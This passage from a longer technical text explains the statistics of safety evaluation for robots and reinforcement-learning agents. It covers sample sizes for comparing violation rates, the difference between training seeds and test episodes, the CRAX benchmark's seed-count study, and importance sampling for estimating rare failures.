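The usual way to choose a sample size sets two requirements. When the robots are equally safe, the test should report a difference at most 5% of the time. When the difference is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time. With n episodes per robot, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is:

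√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n] = √(0.0295 / n)

To meet the first requirement, the test reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around the true one, so to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.01 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives:

n = 2.80² × 0.0295 / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 episodes for each robot

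Comparing agents by their violation rates takes more episodes as the agents become safer. Distinguishing a violation rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 episodes per agent, while distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

When a benchmark has many entrants, some can also rank first by luck. Suppose 20 robots all have a true violation rate of 2% per episode. If each is tested for 100 episodes, two or three will probably have no violations. They would share first place, even though all the differences in the table would be due to chance. Testing the leaders again on new episodes would reveal this with little extra testing.

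### Episodes measure a policy and seeds measure an algorithm

Running more test episodes gives a more precise estimate of how much one trained policy violates the constraints. It doesn't measure what another training run of the algorithm would produce, because all the episodes use a policy from the same training seed. A hospital buying one robot therefore needs many episodes with that robot, while a researcher who claims that one algorithm is safer than another needs many seeds.

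With S seeds and E test episodes for each, the standard error of an algorithm's mean cost is:

√[ (spread between seeds)² / S + (spread between episodes)² / (S × E) ]

Both spreads are standard deviations. More episodes shrink only the second term. If the spread is 10 between seeds and 30 between episodes, the results are:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
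| 3 | 128 | 384 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 3,840 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 38 | 380 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 128 | 1,280 | 3.3 |

With three seeds, running ten times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original number of episodes over ten seeds reduces it by about 40%, but requires seven more training runs. A gap like the one between 24.9 and 25.1 can decide a feasibility-first ranking, but with a standard error of 3.3 it is no evidence that either algorithm is safer.

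The bound for clean records also applies to seeds. If ten seeds all produce policies that meet the limit, up to 26% of the algorithm's training runs might still produce a policy that exceeds it. With three seeds, the figure is 63%.

Huang and colleagues tested released robot-arm models on 2,500 kitchen episodes each, which is enough to describe those particular policies. They attribute the differences between the three versions of GR00T N1.5 to the training data alone, but they had no repeated training runs for any version, so some of those differences could come from the random seed.

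### CRAX's study of seed counts

To choose the number of seeds for CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores from different numbers of seeds. They expressed half the width of each interval as a percentage of the mean and averaged these percentages over the algorithms and over reward and cost. The average was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Each added seed narrows the interval less than the one before, because halving a standard error takes four times as many seeds.

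With the ten seeds they settled on, the interval was about 5% on the point robot's goal and circle tasks, but about 30% on three harder tasks. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

Such occasional failures also make small samples misleading. On two tasks, the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. If one training run in ten fails, a sample of three seeds will contain no failures 73% of the time, and a sample of ten will contain none 35% of the time. The confidence interval does not account for the missed failures, since it can reflect only the variation among the sampled runs.

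Ten seeds seem a reasonable compromise for CRAX, but the study doesn't show how many a safety comparison needs. The average combines reward and cost, which may vary by different amounts. Expressing variation as a percentage of the mean also works poorly for costs, because even a trivial variation becomes a large percentage when the mean cost is near zero.

### Searching for rare failures

When failures are very rare, testers can look for them on purpose. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, ordinary testing needs about 2,800 runs to find one failure and 280,000 to find 100.

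A tester who starts more runs in dangerous situations will find failures faster, as happened with the wheeled robots that started near their unsafe inputs. But like the state-space violation rate, the share of those runs that fail ignores how often the robot gets into each situation in normal use, so it isn't the policy's failure rate.

*Importance sampling* corrects for the search by giving each run a weight:

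weight = probability of the run in normal use / probability of the run in the test

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of runs)

Suppose someone steps out of a side door on 1% of the hospital robot's trips. The robot hits the person on 10% of those trips and never hits anyone otherwise, so its true collision rate is 0.1%. A tester runs 1,000 trips and has someone step out on half of them. About 50 trips, or 5%, end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%.

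In 1,000 ordinary trips, the tester would expect one collision but would see none 37% of the time. The tester would need about 50,000 ordinary trips to match the precision of the weighted test.

The method can fail badly if the tester samples the wrong situations. If the tester runs only side-door trips and the robot also hits people in the lift, the estimate leaves out every collision in the lift. The standard protection is to draw some of the runs from normal use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines this with a statistical model that learns which starting states tend to lead to failure. If a tenth of the runs come from normal use, every run is at least a tenth as likely in the test as it is in practice, so no weight can exceed 10. This limit lets the method bound the failure rate with a stated confidence. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*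 (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) apply importance sampling to errors and failures of language models.

Weights are harder to control when the tester interferes at every step instead of only choosing the start, because the weight of a run is then the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the run's weight is almost 14,000, and if each has a weight of 0.9, it is less than 0.0001. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate, so another test of the same size may give a very different result.

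Setting the weights also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in normal use. In the example, the tester assumed that people step out of the side door on 1% of trips. If the hospital later finds that the true figure is 3%, the estimated collision rate triples to 0.3%. The tester can calculate the new rate from the existing results.
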